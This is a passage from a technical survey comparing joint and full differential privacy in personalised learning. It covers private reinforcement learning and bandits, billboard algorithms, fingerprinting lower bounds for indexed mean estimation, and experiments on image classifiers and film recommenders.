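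Chowdhury and Zhou then recovered the original bound with a different algorithm. Its bonus only has to cover errors in the fixed value function of the best policy, and the proof bounds the remaining error separately. They also analysed local DP, where the noise in the counts and the extra regret due to privacy both grow like √K. A trusted curator therefore reduces regret by more in longer runs.

The minimum regret that privacy must add is still uncertain. The lower bound of Vietri and colleagues is SAH/ε, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of SH², or 250 in the clinic example. Lu and colleagues call a 2023 algorithm by Qiao and Wang the best known for this setting, and report that the part of its regret unrelated to privacy matches the best possible rate.

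Lu and colleagues themselves asked whether an algorithm that already uses random noise to explore needs any additional noise for privacy. They studied randomised least squares value iteration, which adds Gaussian noise to its estimate of each action's value so that it sometimes tries actions that look worse. They proved that the unmodified algorithm satisfies joint DP with

ε = 2AK/(H² · L) + 2 · √(2AK · log(1/δ)/(H² · L)), where L = log(2HSA).

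However, ε grows with the number of episodes, which weakens the guarantee. In the clinic example with δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 1.6 after one patient and about 90 after a thousand. The guarantee also covers only the rewards, because the proof assumes that replacing a patient leaves the recorded conditions and treatments unchanged. A patient's conditions are often more sensitive than the rewards, so a clinic could not rely on this result.

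### When there are too many states to count

Counters are useless if almost every user is in a new state. Two chatbot conversations, for example, are rarely identical. In such cases, the algorithm must choose from a class of functions that predict the value of an action in any state. For general classes of this kind, He and Zhou proved the first joint DP regret bound.

The algorithm gives a higher score to candidate functions that fit the past data and, to encourage exploration, to those that predict a high value for the starting state. It then picks a function with the exponential mechanism and follows the policy derived from it. Each update reuses all the past data, so privacy loss accumulates. To limit this loss, the algorithm updates only once every B episodes.

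If B is too small, there are many updates and each one needs a lot of noise. If B is too large, the policy is usually out of date. Let η be the weight of the exploration part of the score. Keeping only K, B, η and ε, the regret bound contains the terms

B + η + (K/η) · √(K/B)/ε.

The best η makes the last two terms equal, at K^(3/4)/(B^(1/4) · √ε). Setting this equal to B gives B = K^(3/5)/ε^(2/5), and the regret due to privacy grows at the same rate. With 100,000 episodes and ε = 1, the algorithm would update its policy 100 times, once every 1,000 episodes. Without privacy, the regret grows like √K, which is about 316 here, compared with 1,000 for K^(3/5). Both figures leave out other factors, including the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and a measure of how widely different policies spread over the states.

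The main theorem also needs a strong assumption called Bellman completeness. Roughly, if the algorithm takes any function in its class of candidate value functions and works backwards one step, the result must also be in the class. He and Zhou could weaken this assumption if each action has a predictable effect on the state. The class then only needs to contain the true value function. This condition often holds for language models, where the next state is the text so far plus the new token.

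The best established rate for methods that learn values directly is still K^(3/5). Two papers claimed a rate of √K for linear Markov decision processes, a standard model in which transition probabilities are linear in known features, but He and Zhou found gaps in both proofs. The proofs limit privacy loss by updating the policy only when a certain matrix has grown enough, which should happen about log K times. The exact matrix grows whenever data arrives, as the argument requires, but noise can make the private version shrink.

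A related model, the linear mixture model, does have a √K algorithm, which can keep all the statistics it needs as running sums in a tree. In linear Markov decision processes, each new value estimate changes the regression targets, so the algorithm must reprocess the old data and release a new noisy result.

*Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) avoids the shrinking-matrix problem by applying the growth argument to hypothetical noise-free matrices, then bounding how much the real matrices differ from them. Users' preferences can differ and change, and users may even choose their reward functions after seeing the statistics the algorithm has released. Joint DP protects these functions as well as what happened in each episode. Over K episodes, the regret grows like K^(3/4), while the privacy terms grow only like K^(5/8) and K^(1/2).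 For 100,000 episodes, these powers are about 5,600, 1,300 and 316.

Privacy thus adds only a lower-order term to the regret, but partly because the regret bound is weak even without privacy. When the rewards are linear in the same features as the transitions, non-private algorithms achieve √K regret, but they recompute their regression in every episode, which would be hard to make private. He's method also assumes that the algorithm sees each user's whole reward function after the episode, including the rewards for actions it did not take. For arbitrary reward functions, the noise grows with the number of states, and He's paper leaves open whether any joint DP algorithm can avoid this.

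### Releasing every policy under DP

*Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (Attias, Levy and colleagues, September 2026) presents a differentially private contextual-bandit algorithm with near-optimal regret. This does not contradict Shariff and Sheffet's proof, because the two results cover different outputs.

The algorithm divides the rounds into periods of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the same policy throughout each period. At the end of a period, it runs a private regression on that period's data alone to predict each action's loss in each context. It then discards the data and turns the predictor into the policy for the next period. A million rounds take 20 periods and only 19 regressions.

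Each user's data enters at most one regression, and data from the last period enters none. All later predictors and policies depend on a user only through that regression's private output, so they are post-processing. If each of the 19 regressions satisfies DP with ε = 1, then so does the entire sequence of predictors and policies.

To choose an action in a period of length B, the algorithm picks a whole number k from 0 to B − 1 at random. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−ηk · predicted loss), where η is a fixed learning rate. If k is small, all actions are about equally likely, so the algorithm explores. If k is large, it nearly always picks the action with the lowest predicted loss. Earlier algorithms of this type added a bonus for rarely tried actions, but Attias and colleagues prove that near-optimal regret is possible without one.

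For A actions, T rounds and a finite class of F candidate predictors, the regret is at most about

√(AT · log F) · (1 + 1/√ε),

up to logarithms, with δ = 0 in the privacy guarantee. The factor for privacy is 2 at ε = 1 and about 4.2 at ε = 0.1. Regret still grows only like √T.

The guarantee covers the predictors and the policies, but not the contexts, the observed losses or the actions that individual users receive. In the two-arm example, the algorithm could release the policy "arm 1 in context 1, arm 2 in context 2", which reveals nothing about who arrived in round t. Shariff and Sheffet's proof is about whether the algorithm chooses arm 1 in round t, which Attias and colleagues do not release.

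If the company also published the actions, the guarantee would fail. Suppose a policy picks the better arm 99 per cent of the time. To an observer who sees arm 1, context 1 is 99 times as likely to have produced it as context 2. Publishing that single action would require an ε of at least ln 99, or about 4.6, if δ is zero. In the terms used here, the algorithm satisfies full DP only if the policies are its only outputs. Once each user also receives an action, it satisfies joint DP by the billboard lemma, as Attias and colleagues point out.

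Their method also works beyond linear models. Clicks, for example, are yes-or-no outcomes, and a logistic curve often fits their probability better than a straight line. Such a model is a generalised linear bandit. The two running sums that LinUCB uses no longer determine the best fit, so adding noise to those sums is not enough to make the method private. Attias and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sarmasarkar that studies joint DP for these models. Their own result applies to any class of predictors that contains the true one and has a sufficiently accurate private regression method.

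This flexibility requires stronger assumptions about the users. Attias and colleagues assume that each round's context and losses are independent draws from one fixed distribution, whereas Shariff and Sheffet's bound allows arbitrary contexts. A shop whose customers change with the seasons violates this assumption, so the regret bound might not hold there, although the privacy guarantee still would. The version for finite classes also uses the exponential mechanism, which can be too slow if the class is large. Other regression methods have their own errors, which appear in the regret bound.

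## How much more data does a public output need than private individual outputs?

Even when a useful public output exists under DP, like the policies that Attias and colleagues release, it may require far more users than private individual outputs of the same accuracy. Aliakbarpour and colleagues calculated this difference for a problem simple enough to work out by hand. They compared four goals, each at least as hard to reach as the one before.

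### From one observer to future users

The easiest goal is one-observer DP, which protects user i against an attacker who sees the output of one other user. For every two different users i and j, replacing all of user i's data may multiply the probability of any event about user j's output by at most e^ε, plus δ. (The printed definition has user i's output in place of user j's, which is a slip.)

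Joint DP covers all the other users' outputs together, so it implies one-observer DP. The reverse is false, as the earlier example of two users comparing their random bits showed.

A billboard algorithm satisfies joint DP by the billboard lemma, but it is more restricted than joint DP requires because anything the curator tells one user must be visible to every user.

The hardest goal is to help future users whose data the algorithm has not seen. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari et al., 2023) distinguishes two kinds of learning from related tasks. In multitask learning, the algorithm gets a fixed set of tasks and must output an accurate model for each. In metalearning, it must output common information that is easy to adapt to new tasks of the same kind. A private metalearning algorithm publishes a DP message, as a billboard algorithm does, but its success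 depends on how useful that message is to a new user.

### One average for each user

Suppose a genetic-testing company tests each of its t customers for d genetic variants, recording +1 if a variant is present and −1 if it is absent. Each customer wants to know how common one particular variant is in the population, perhaps because it is linked to an illness in their family.

Aliakbarpour and colleagues call this problem indexed mean estimation. Customer i supplies a list of d values and the index jᵢ of a variant, and wants to know that variant's mean. The values are independent draws with unknown means p₁, …, p_d, which are the same for all customers. The index is also private, since it may reveal which illness the customer is worried about.

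The error is the squared difference between the answer and the true mean, averaged over all customers and divided by 4 to keep it between 0 and 1. Without privacy, the company can answer with the average of the t recorded values, and the error is at most 1/(4t).

To protect privacy, the company adds Gaussian noise to the averages in every case, and only the sensitivity differs. Replacing one customer's data moves each average by at most 2/t. Under one-observer DP, the attacker sees a single average, so the sensitivity is 2/t. Under joint DP, the attacker may see t − 1 averages, each about a different variant. All of them can move by 2/t at once, so the sensitivity is (2/t) · √(t − 1). A billboard shows all d averages, so its sensitivity is (2/t) · √d.

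The noise is proportional to the sensitivity, so the squared error due to privacy is proportional to the square of the sensitivity. This squared error is therefore proportional to the number of averages the attacker can see, which is 1, t − 1 or d.

The table gives the results for t = 10,000, d = 1,000,000 and ε = 1. The third column ignores constants and logarithms. The last column includes them for Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁶.

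| Goal | Error, up to constants and logarithms | Example, ignoring these | Example, with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1/t | 0.0001 | 0.000025 |
| One-observer DP | 1/t + 1/(ε²t²) | 0.0001 | 0.000025 |
| Joint DP | 1/t + 1/(ε²t) | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |
| Billboard, for current users | 1/t + d/(ε²t²) | 0.0101 | 0.29 |
| Billboard, for future users | 1/t + d/(ε²t²) | 0.0101 | 0.29 |

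The constants matter. With the Gaussian formula from the first section, the noise has a standard deviation of 5.35 times the sensitivity, which is about 0.001 for one observer, 0.107 for joint DP and 1.07 for the billboard. An error of 0.107 in the average is about five percentage points in the share of people who have the variant, so the average may still be useful. The billboard is useless at this size, because a company that ignored its data and always answered 0 would have an error of at most 0.25, which is better than 0.29.

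The company would need 100,000 customers instead of 10,000 to reduce the billboard's noise to 0.107. In general, if joint DP reaches a given noise level with t users and d is larger than t, a billboard needs about √(d/t) times as many users to match it. Once there are as many users as variants, the company can publish everything with no more noise than the separate answers would need.

The billboard figures also apply to full DP, as long as the company publishes all the averages and each customer looks up the relevant one in private. If the company instead sent each customer a single number, full DP would make that number nearly independent of the customer's question, as in the allocation problem.

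One-observer DP needs almost no extra data in this example, but its guarantee weakens quickly when customers pool their answers. The company adds independent noise to each answer, so we can calculate how much a group learns. At δ = 10⁻⁶, ε rises from 1 for a single observer to about 3.3 for ten observers and 11.6 for a hundred. A company that expects at most c customers to collude could add enough noise to protect c pooled averages, and the privacy term would then be c/(ε²t²). This is a compromise between the one-observer and joint DP rows, but the guarantee weakens if more than c customers collude.

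### Why a billboard also has to serve newcomers

Publishing only the averages that customers asked for would violate DP, because the selection would reveal what they had asked about. If only one customer is interested in a variant, that variant's average would appear on the billboard when the customer's data is in the dataset and be missing otherwise. The company therefore publishes all million averages, even though publishing only those its 10,000 customers requested would need no more noise than joint DP.

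Perhaps a cleverer billboard could favour the current customers without giving them away. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that this is impossible beyond a certain point. If a billboard algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-DP and its current users have an average error of α, a newcomer of the same kind has an expected error of at most

e^ε · α + δ.

"Of the same kind" means that the users and the newcomer are exchangeable, which means that swapping any two of them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The error must lie between 0 and 1.

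To prove this, let D be the data of the t current users, and let Dᵢ be D with user i's data replaced by the newcomer's. The newcomer reads a billboard that the curator computed from D, which does not contain the newcomer's data. By exchangeability, the newcomer's expected error equals user i's expected error when reading a billboard computed from Dᵢ, which does not contain user i's data.

D and Dᵢ differ in one person's data, so the DP inequality applies to them. For fixed user data, user i's error is a function of the billboard message. The inequality for events extends to the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, because that average is the integral, over thresholds from 0 to 1, of the probability that the function exceeds the threshold. User i's expected error with the billboard from Dᵢ is therefore at most e^ε times the expected error with the billboard from D, plus δ.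 Averaging over all t users turns the expected error with the billboard from D into α and gives the bound.

If current users have an error of 0.01, the bound on a newcomer's error is about 0.011 at ε = 0.1 and 0.027 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the bound is above 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

Conversely, suppose a private metalearning algorithm gives newcomers an expected error of α. If the people who supplied the training data apply the published message to their own data, DP limits their expected error to e^ε · α + δ. For small ε, designing a billboard for current users is therefore nearly the same problem as designing one for future users.

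This explains why a billboard needs more data in the genetic example. A newcomer could ask about any of the million variants, so the billboard needs reasonable estimates for most of them. A curator who answers in private needs only one estimate per customer, and may use the customer's index to choose it.

In return for the extra data, the company gets a billboard that newcomers can use without giving anyone their data, as with the shared matrix in Private FedRep. A curator who answers in private would have to compute another answer for each newcomer, using up more of the existing customers' privacy budget each time.

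### Why better noise would not close the gap

The errors in the table come from one method, so a better algorithm might remove the difference. To rule this out, Aliakbarpour and colleagues use fingerprinting, a technique that shows that accurate answers must leave detectable traces of the data.

An attacker who knows customer i's genetic data and the true means can try to find out whether the company used this customer's data. For each answer they can see, the attacker multiplies the answer's error by the difference between customer i's value for that variant and the true mean. This product tends to be positive if customer i's data pulled the answer towards customer i's value. The attacker adds up the products to get a score for customer i.

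The fingerprinting lemma concerns one variant whose true mean is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. For any method of estimating the mean from t customers' values, the expected total of the t products, one per customer, is at least 1/3 minus the expected squared error. A method that always answers 0 reveals nothing about any customer, and its expected squared error is exactly 1/3. Any method with a smaller expected squared error must have a positive expected total, so its output reveals some information about the customers' values.

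Now suppose every customer asks about a different variant, and let a be the average squared error of the answers. If a is small, the traces in each answer add up to about 1/3, so the traces in all t answers add up to about t/3. Each customer's score is then about 1/3 on average. Leaving out each customer's own answer, which a joint DP attacker can't see, changes this average only slightly if a is small.

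If the company replaced customer i's data with a stranger's, the score would have an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of at most about √(t · a). Under joint DP with ε up to about 1, using customer i's real data instead can raise the expected score by at most a small multiple of ε times that standard deviation, plus a term that is negligible if δ is far below 1/t. So 1/3 can be at most of order ε · √(t · a), and a must be at least of order 1/(ε²t), which is the privacy term for joint DP in the table.

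With a billboard, the attacker can use all d averages. These must be accurate on average because the billboard also has to serve newcomers, and their traces add up to about d/3. Each customer's score is then about d/(3t). Without the customer's data, the score's standard deviation is at most about √(d · a). By the same reasoning as before, a must be at least of order d/(ε²t²), again matching the table. No other method can improve on Gaussian noise by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

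However, the constants in these proofs are very small. For the example's million variants and 10,000 customers, the proven lower bound on a billboard's error is below one millionth. The theorems therefore establish how the errors grow with t and d, but not that every billboard algorithm would do a hundred times worse than joint DP at this size.

The joint DP theorem also assumes that d is at least a constant times t², which would be more than the example has. The proof needs this only because it picks the customers' variants at random and wants few of them to coincide. If we give each customer a different variant from the start, the same argument works whenever d is at least t. (In the appendix, a factor of t goes missing in the last steps of both joint DP proofs. Restoring it gives the bounds in the theorems.)

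Similar attacks are possible on real models. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios et al., 2025) studies neural networks that turn each input into a short vector, called an embedding, which every user's personal model uses. For example, people with small photo libraries might train such a network together and then each fit their own photo-tagging model on top of it.

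The attacker submits inputs, looks at the embeddings, and tries to determine whether a particular person took part in the training. The attack exploits the tendency of embeddings of the same person's data to depend on each other. Unlike the attacks on forecasting models described earlier, it requires no shadow models. Abascal and colleagues tested it on image and text data, including photographs of faces and posts from Stack Overflow. It worked even when the attacker had only new samples from the person, and considerably better when the attacker had the actual training samples. Their theoretical analysis of mean estimation showed the same difference between the two attackers. Publishing a shared component can therefore reveal who took part in the training, even if the component is meant to contain only what users have in common.

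### Predicting labels instead of averages

Machine learning is more often about predictions than about averages, so Aliakbarpour and colleagues also constructed a classification version of the problem. Each user has a record with d features and a label, all +1 or −1, and wants to predict the label from one particular feature j. The label and feature j agree with probability (1 + pⱼ)/2, where pⱼ measures how strongly they are related. The best rule is therefore to predict the feature's value if pⱼ is positive and the opposite value if pⱼ is negative. In the records of users interested in other features, feature j has mean pⱼ, so these records help to estimate pⱼ.

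Only the sign of pⱼ matters, and getting it wrong raises the rate of wrong predictions by |pⱼ|. The curator can calculate the same noisy averages as before and use only their signs. If an average is off by 0.05, its sign can be wrong only when |pⱼ| is at most 0.05, so the mistake costs at most five percentage points. The extra error is therefore of the same order as the typical error in the average, which is the square root of the squared errors above:

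| Goal | Extra error rate, up to constants and logarithms | Example, ignoring these |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1/√t | 1% |
| One-observer DP | 1/√t + 1/(εt) | 1.01% |
| Joint DP | 1/√t + 1/(ε√t) | 2% |
| Billboard, for current or future users | 1/√t + √d/(εt) | 11% |

The usual fingerprinting lemma is not enough to prove matching lower bounds, because if pⱼ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, it is usually far from zero and even a crude estimate has the right sign. Aliakbarpour and colleagues therefore draw each pⱼ from a narrow interval around zero, with a width proportional to the error they want to rule out. The signs are hard to guess there, and their new lemma shows that an algorithm that guesses them well must reveal information about the data. The resulting lower bounds for joint DP and billboards match the privacy terms in the table.

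### How far the gap reaches

Both problems were designed to show the difference, and small changes can remove it. The difference requires that d be larger than t and that each user need only a small part of what the billboard would contain. If every customer asked about r variants instead of one, the separate answers would contain r · t averages, and Gaussian noise would have to hide one person's effect on nearly all of them. In the example, joint DP loses its advantage once each customer asks about 100 variants.

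A large keyboard model is a poor candidate for separate private outputs, even though it may have far more parameters than users. Every phone needs all the parameters, so sending each phone its own noisy copy would only give colluding users more information.

The billboard needs more data than joint DP only if the users' interests are also secret. If the company were willing to reveal which variants its customers had asked about, it could publish only the averages for those variants, and the billboard would have the same error as joint DP up to constant factors.

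The film-rating example is closer to a realistic personalisation task. Snedeker and colleagues publish a matrix of 100 numbers for 20,000 users. If the curator instead sent every user a finished model with 50 coefficients, it would release a million numbers. The billboard is the better choice by this count, but the comparison only covers methods that add noise directly to the outputs. Snedeker and colleagues' error bound is for one particular algorithm, so a jointly private algorithm without a billboard might do better.

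Each user in the genetic example also contributes only one record per variant. Agarwal, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy*, calculated how many people a curator needs to publish a whole d-dimensional mean if each person has m records. Their accuracy goal is stricter, because α is the distance between the estimated and true vectors over all coordinates together. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of people is

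d/(α²m) + d/(αε√m) + d/(α^{k/(k−1)} · εm) + d/ε,

where k says how many moments of the data are bounded. Data with fewer extreme values allow a larger k. For d = 1,000, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and very large k, the four terms are:

| Records per person | Sampling error | Second term | Third term | Fourth term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
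| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |

Increasing m, the number of records per person, at first greatly reduces the number of people needed to estimate a public mean. But the last term does not depend on m, so the curator always needs on the order of d/ε people, however much data each person has. In indexed mean estimation under joint DP, by contrast, the number of people needed for a given error does not depend on d.

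The closest practical match to the genetic example is probably a service with a huge catalogue and comparatively few users, where each user needs information about a few items and wants to keep those items secret. It is unclear how common such services are. Aliakbarpour and colleagues observe that most jointly private algorithms are billboards, and researchers have continued to build them. Lu and colleagues use the billboard lemma for reinforcement learning, and *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) uses it to choose an action for each user in turn. The popularity of billboards is weak evidence that the gap rarely matters, because they are also popular for being easy to prove private, and a designer who never looks for an alternative would not notice the extra data a billboard needs.

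## What accuracy have the two guarantees given in experiments?

Error bounds leave out constants and mostly cover simple models, so a designer can't use them to predict how accurate a neural network will be under each guarantee. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test. It uses two public sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes), to compare joint DP, full DP and training alone.

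### Joint DP, full DP and training alone

Huang and colleagues took 10,000 training images from each set and divided them equally among 4 to 512 data owners. An owner could be one person with a phone or an organisation, such as a hospital, that holds many people's data. Each owner had images from at most eight of the ten classes, so the owners needed somewhat different models.

The network has two convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, followed by two parallel final layers whose outputs it averages. In the joint DP version, each owner trains one of the final layers on its own data without noise, and all the owners jointly train the rest with noise. In the full DP version, they jointly train the whole network with noise. Both versions use ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

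| Dataset | Owners | Images per owner | Training alone | Shared, no privacy | Full DP | Joint DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64 | 156 | 92.1 | 94.0 | 69.8 | 76.5 |
| MNIST | 128 | 78 | 86.4 | 93.8 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| MNIST | 256 | 39 | 76.8 | 92.0 | 74.0 | 78.4 |
| MNIST | 512 | 20 | 72.4 | 93.3 | 60.2 | 74.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 64 | 156 | 85.0 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 128 | 78 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
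| FashionMNIST | 256 | 39 | 64.9 | 80.1 | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| FashionMNIST | 512 | 20 | 63.6 | 82.4 | 64.8 | 66.7 |

Joint DP is more accurate than full DP in every row, but often by less than the variation between runs. With 128 owners on MNIST, for example, the gap is 0.9 points and the variation is about 2 points. The 14-point gap with 512 owners is more convincing, although the variation there was 6 to 8 points.

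Training alone was more accurate than either private method when each owner had at least 78 images. With four owners, it reached 94.5 per cent on MNIST, compared with 46.6 per cent for joint DP. With 256 or more owners, joint DP beat training alone by two to four percentage points, and full DP also beat training alone in two of those four cases.

Joint DP's advantage over full DP seems to come from avoiding noise rather than from personalisation itself. Joint DP was more accurate for ε up to 10, but the fully shared model began to overtake it at larger ε, where there was less noise and the personal layer reduced accuracy.

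It also mattered which layer the owners kept. In a test on MNIST, accuracy was 74.0 per cent with no personal layer and 78.4 per cent with a personal final layer, but only 18.6 per cent if both convolutional layers were personal. The shared layers then receive a different kind of input from every owner and can't learn much. (The caption for this test gives 128 owners, but the scores match those for 256.)

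### What the ε in that comparison covers

These scores are for record-level privacy, because each person in the main experiment contributed one image to an owner. If the owner is one person with a phone, user-level privacy has to cover all of that owner's images.

Huang and colleagues also tested larger privacy units. With 256 owners and ε = 3, joint DP's accuracy on MNIST was 81.2 per cent when each person had one image, 69.6 per cent with two, 37.2 per cent with five and 24.0 per cent with twenty. Owners who trained alone got 76.8 per cent throughout. At ε = 1, full DP's accuracy fell from 74.0 to 10.9 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten digits. In this experiment, an owner who wanted user-level privacy would usually have done better to train alone.

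Part of this decline may occur because the proof derives the user-level guarantee from the group-privacy conversion, which can require far more noise than clipping each person's whole contribution.

The proof for single records also has a gap. It assumes that changing one image affects only the training steps that use that image, but the image also changes the owner's personal parameters, which get no noise and affect the gradients computed on all the owner's other images. The stated ε for joint DP may therefore be too low. The full DP version doesn't have this problem because it has no noise-free layer, so the two columns may compare accuracy at different levels of privacy, which would favour joint DP. Private FedRep also avoids the problem, because it clips everything a user sends in a round.

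The δ is large as well, since 10⁻⁴ is enough to let an algorithm publish one of the 10,000 images at random.

### Is a personal model enough?

Huang and colleagues applied full DP to one model that everybody shares. In *Private Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Wu and Smith (2021) gave every user a personal model and applied full DP to all the models together. They used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, and protected all of each writer's data. They treated the personal models as one long list of parameters and trained them with DP-SGD. As the theory predicts, accuracy was only marginally better than random guessing and far worse than that of a single shared model with DP.

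One joint DP method is a billboard algorithm. In each round, the server publishes a noisy average model. A random group of 100 users train their own models, with a penalty for moving far from this average, and send back the changes. The server clips each change, averages them and adds noise. The personal models were more accurate than a single private model at the same ε, for values from 0.05 to 4, on FEMNIST, celebrity photos and Stack Overflow posts.

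The two sides of that comparison also differ in that only one has personal models. Hu and colleagues therefore also let each user fine-tune the single private model on their own data. By the billboard lemma, the fine-tuned models satisfy joint DP with the same ε, so the two columns below have the same guarantee. The table gives percentage accuracy on FEMNIST after ordinary fine-tuning in both cases.

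| User-level ε | Shared model, then fine-tuning | Hu and colleagues' method, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| 0.8 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 67.7 |
| No privacy | 81.2 | 83.2 |

The special training method adds at most about four points here, and nothing at ε = 0.8. The results varied more with three other ways of fine-tuning, but the best version of each method still differed by less than two points at ε = 0.8 and ε = 2. A developer who already has a model trained with user-level DP can therefore get much of the benefit of joint DP by fine-tuning it on each device.

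Accuracy hardly changes between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.8, even though the shared part gets much less noise at 0.8. Perhaps most of the accuracy at these values comes from the users' own data. If so, users training alone might have done nearly as well. Hu and colleagues compare their method with shared and fine-tuned models, but not with training alone. They set δ to one divided by the number of users, which is as permissive as in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

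### Recommending films

Training only on one's own data is a much weaker option for recommendations. A person's ratings show which films they liked, but not how those films relate to the thousands they haven't seen. Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied recommendation with user-level joint DP in *Private Alternating Least Squares*.

Their method gives every user and every film a short vector, called a factor, and predicts a rating as the inner product of the two. Unlike in the earlier film example, nobody supplies facts about the films, so the algorithm has to learn both sets of factors from the ratings. It alternates between two steps:

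1. It computes each user's factor u exactly, by least squares, from the current film factors and the user's own ratings.
2. For each film, it adds up the matrices uuᵀ and the vectors (rating × u) over the users who rated it. It adds Gaussian noise to both sums and solves for the film's factor.

The film factors form the billboard, so the users' factors need no noise. To limit any one person's influence, the algorithm clips the length of u and the size of each rating, and uses at most k ratings per user.

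Suppose the noise in each sum has a standard deviation of σ times the largest contribution that one rating can make. After T rounds, the guarantee is

ε = ρ² + 2ρ · √(ln(1/δ)), where ρ² = kT/σ².

With 50 ratings per user, two rounds, σ = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε of about 7.8. (The theorem in the paper counts the two noisy sums as one, so its σ is too small by a factor of √2. The noise levels listed for the experiments match the formula above.)

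The noise is the same for every film. With σ = 10, it hardly affects a film with 10,000 ratings, but it overwhelms a film with ten. The top fifth of the films in their data received more than 85 per cent of the ratings, so Chien and colleagues learn factors only for popular films and predict a user's own average rating for the others. When a user has rated too many of the popular films, the algorithm keeps only the user's ratings of the least popular among them, so that these films get more data.

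They tested the method on two datasets from the film site MovieLens. On the first, the task was to predict ratings between 0.5 and 5, scored by root-mean-square error, so lower is better. On the second, the task was to pick 20 films for each user, scored by the share of the user's held-out films that appeared among those 20, with an adjustment for users with more than 20 held-out films.

| | MovieLens 10M (error) | MovieLens 20M (films found) |
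|---|---|---|
| Users | 69,878 | 136,677 |
| Films | 10,677 | 20,108 |
| Joint DP, ε = 1 | 0.940 | 31.2% |
| Joint DP, ε = 5 | 0.873 | 33.3% |
| Joint DP, ε = 10 | 0.853 | 33.7% |
| Joint DP, ε = 20 | 0.837 | 34.4% |
| Same type of model without privacy | 0.785 | 36.0% |

The non-private figure for MovieLens 20M comes from earlier work, which also reported 41.4 per cent for a more complex neural network. The test users for this task took no part in the training and computed their factors afterwards from some of their own ratings, so the scores measure how well the billboard works for new users.

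On MovieLens 10M, limiting each user to 50 ratings raised the non-private model's error from 0.785 to 0.812, and adding the noise for ε = 10 raised it to about 0.854. Discarding data therefore caused about two-fifths of the loss in accuracy. A better way to limit each user's influence might avoid that part of the loss.

The previous best private method, a 2018 algorithm based on Frank–Wolfe optimisation, did clearly worse than the new method. On the 400 most popular films, the new method's error was 7 to 11.6 per cent lower, and it was still lower when the method was trained on only 16,000 of the 69,692 users. McSherry and Mironov's 2009 recommender did worse than a baseline that always predicted the same average rating.

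Pal and colleagues cite these results as evidence that billboards allow much more accurate private learning. However, the earlier methods also used joint DP, so the improvement comes from a better algorithm, not a weaker guarantee. Snedeker and colleagues tested Private FedRep on synthetic data, also without a full DP comparison. Chien and colleagues' values of ε leave out the privacy loss from choosing settings such as the number of films to train on, which they tuned separately for each ε.

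### When personalisation makes up for noise

A designer can also choose how much to personalise. Bietti and colleagues give each user a model w + θᵢ, with w shared by everyone and θᵢ personal. Every user's data updates both parts, but users send the server only their clipped gradients for w, and the server averages these with added noise. A parameter α sets how fast w learns relative to θᵢ. At α = 0 each user trains alone, and as α grows the method approaches a single shared model.

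They work out when training alone is better in the simplest case, in which all users need exactly the same model. Personalisation then has no benefit except to avoid noise. Let N be the number of users, d the number of shared parameters, G the greatest possible length of a gradient and s² the variance of the gradients. Ignoring constants and an error term that shrinks quickly, a smaller α is better once each user has at least

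N(N − 1) · s²ε² / (d · G² · ln(1/δ))

records. With 1,000 users, 100 parameters, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁴ and s as large as G, the threshold is about 1,100 records per user. At ε = 0.1 it is only 11. With 10,000 users and ε = 1, it rises to about 109,000, so almost everybody should rely on the shared model. (The paper describes the threshold as linear in ε, but its formula contains ε².) If users need different models, Bietti and colleagues expect personal training to pay off sooner.

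Their experiments, which all use user-level joint DP with δ = 10⁻⁴, follow this pattern. In a synthetic problem, 1,000 users shared 95 of 100 coefficients and differed slightly in the other five. The shared model learned faster at first, but at the higher noise levels, training alone did better than every mixture after about 2,000 records per user.

On Stack Overflow, the task was to predict the tags of questions from 500 users, each with 300 to 500 training documents. Without privacy, a mixture worked best. With noise, models that relied heavily on the shared part quickly got worse, and a small α worked best at reasonable privacy levels. Personalisation made up for much of the noise because these users had plenty of their own data.

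Training alone generally did poorly at recognising handwritten digits from 1,000 users with about 100 training images each, probably because digits look similar whoever writes them. A small α still helped when the privacy requirement was strict, but less than on Stack Overflow. When Bietti and colleagues used a neural network with shared feature layers, training alone did very poorly because those layers kept their random starting values without a server.

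This last comparison is unfair to training alone, since a real phone could train its own feature layers or start from a public model. The comparisons also favor mixtures, because the options for α include both training alone and the single shared model, so the best α can never score worse than either. Bietti and colleagues also chose the best learning rate for each plotted point, to show the best achievable performance. A company would have to make these choices in advance or use some of its privacy budget to make them.

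### Recommenders and language models since 2025

Results from small image classifiers and recommenders from 2021 to 2023 are weak evidence of how accurate a current system would be. More recent experiments use larger models, but the ones below don't compare user-level joint DP with user-level full DP.

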